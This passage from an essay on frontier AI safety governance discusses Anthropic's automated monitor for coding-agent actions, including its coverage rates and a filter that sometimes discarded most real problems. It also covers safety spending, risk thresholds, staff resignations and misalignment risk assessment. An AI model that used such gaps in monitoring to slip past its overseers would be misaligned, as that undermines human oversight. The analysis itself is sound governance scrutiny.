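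According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's August report, an automated monitor at the company covers a quarter of the exchanges in which a model using the most common coding tools might take an impactful action. Coverage of other traffic is much lower, in some cases 0.2% or less. A second stage then discards likely false alarms, reducing them about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

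Fifty a week is roughly 2,600 a year. Whether that is enough depends on how many serious cases the filters miss, and hiring more readers would not catch those. Anthropic could monitor a larger share of the traffic or discard fewer alarms, but the cost of both would rise as its staff relied more on AI. Without a risk tolerance, it has no fixed standard for deciding how much more to do.

Anthropic doesn't lack money. Its first prospectus showed that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. These figures don't show how much it spends on safety. Even if a company's safety budget rises, its protection could shrink relative to the danger. If it doubled its safety spending while running ten times as many AI agents, it would spend a fifth as much on safety per agent.

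There are even fewer figures on staffing. In the SaferAI study, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit. These scores are from 2025 and cover only what the companies had written down, but they suggest few companies had anyone whose main job was to check whether safety work was keeping up with the risk.

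### What critics say and how the companies reply

Some people who worked on safety at these companies have left because they did not trust how decisions were made. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

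Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because the person who writes a company's safety reports sees how the company draws public conclusions from its evidence. But both people who resigned were judging the companies as a whole, and two resignations can't show how often a company has ignored a stated limit. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Its two pauses support the claim that it slows down, at least after an incident.

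Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, is also worried. He gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. These views are consistent because the danger comes mainly from models that don't exist yet. But a company that assesses only its present models could truthfully rate the risk "low" in every report until shortly before a disaster. The August report assesses misalignment risk only for present models, and Mowshowitz would like future editions to project the risk from later ones too.

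Critics also suspect that companies will move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants the standard of evidence to be much higher when a model is about to cross the threshold. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but crosses no threshold, so in both cases the threshold would be a poor guide to what they do.

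Anthropic's conduct in November only partly fits this suspicion. The company had revised the research threshold twice in the preceding months, but it declared the threshold met while the evidence was still ambiguous. It could have cited METR's lower figures or the uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 as reasons not to do so.

Williams and Freund had argued that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Once the company stopped promising to halt, an admission no longer threatened to force a pause, so the company also had less reason to avoid one. Its candour in November, after that change, is what one would expect if Williams and Freund were right.

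Commercial pressure on this threshold is strong. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The threshold is therefore meant to warn of something that, on his reading, Anthropic has told investors it needs to achieve. He also reads the filing as ruling out most kinds of slowing down unless the whole industry does the same.

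In the August report, Anthropic replies that its work does more good than harm, citing its safeguards, its disclosures, its support for legislation and its decision to delay the general release of Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for these but thinks it can't judge its own case objectively. He also credits it for disclosing many embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet about, and the report moderately improved his opinion of the company. Aaron Scher, whom he quotes, also praised the disclosures but thought the repeated training mistakes showed "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence".
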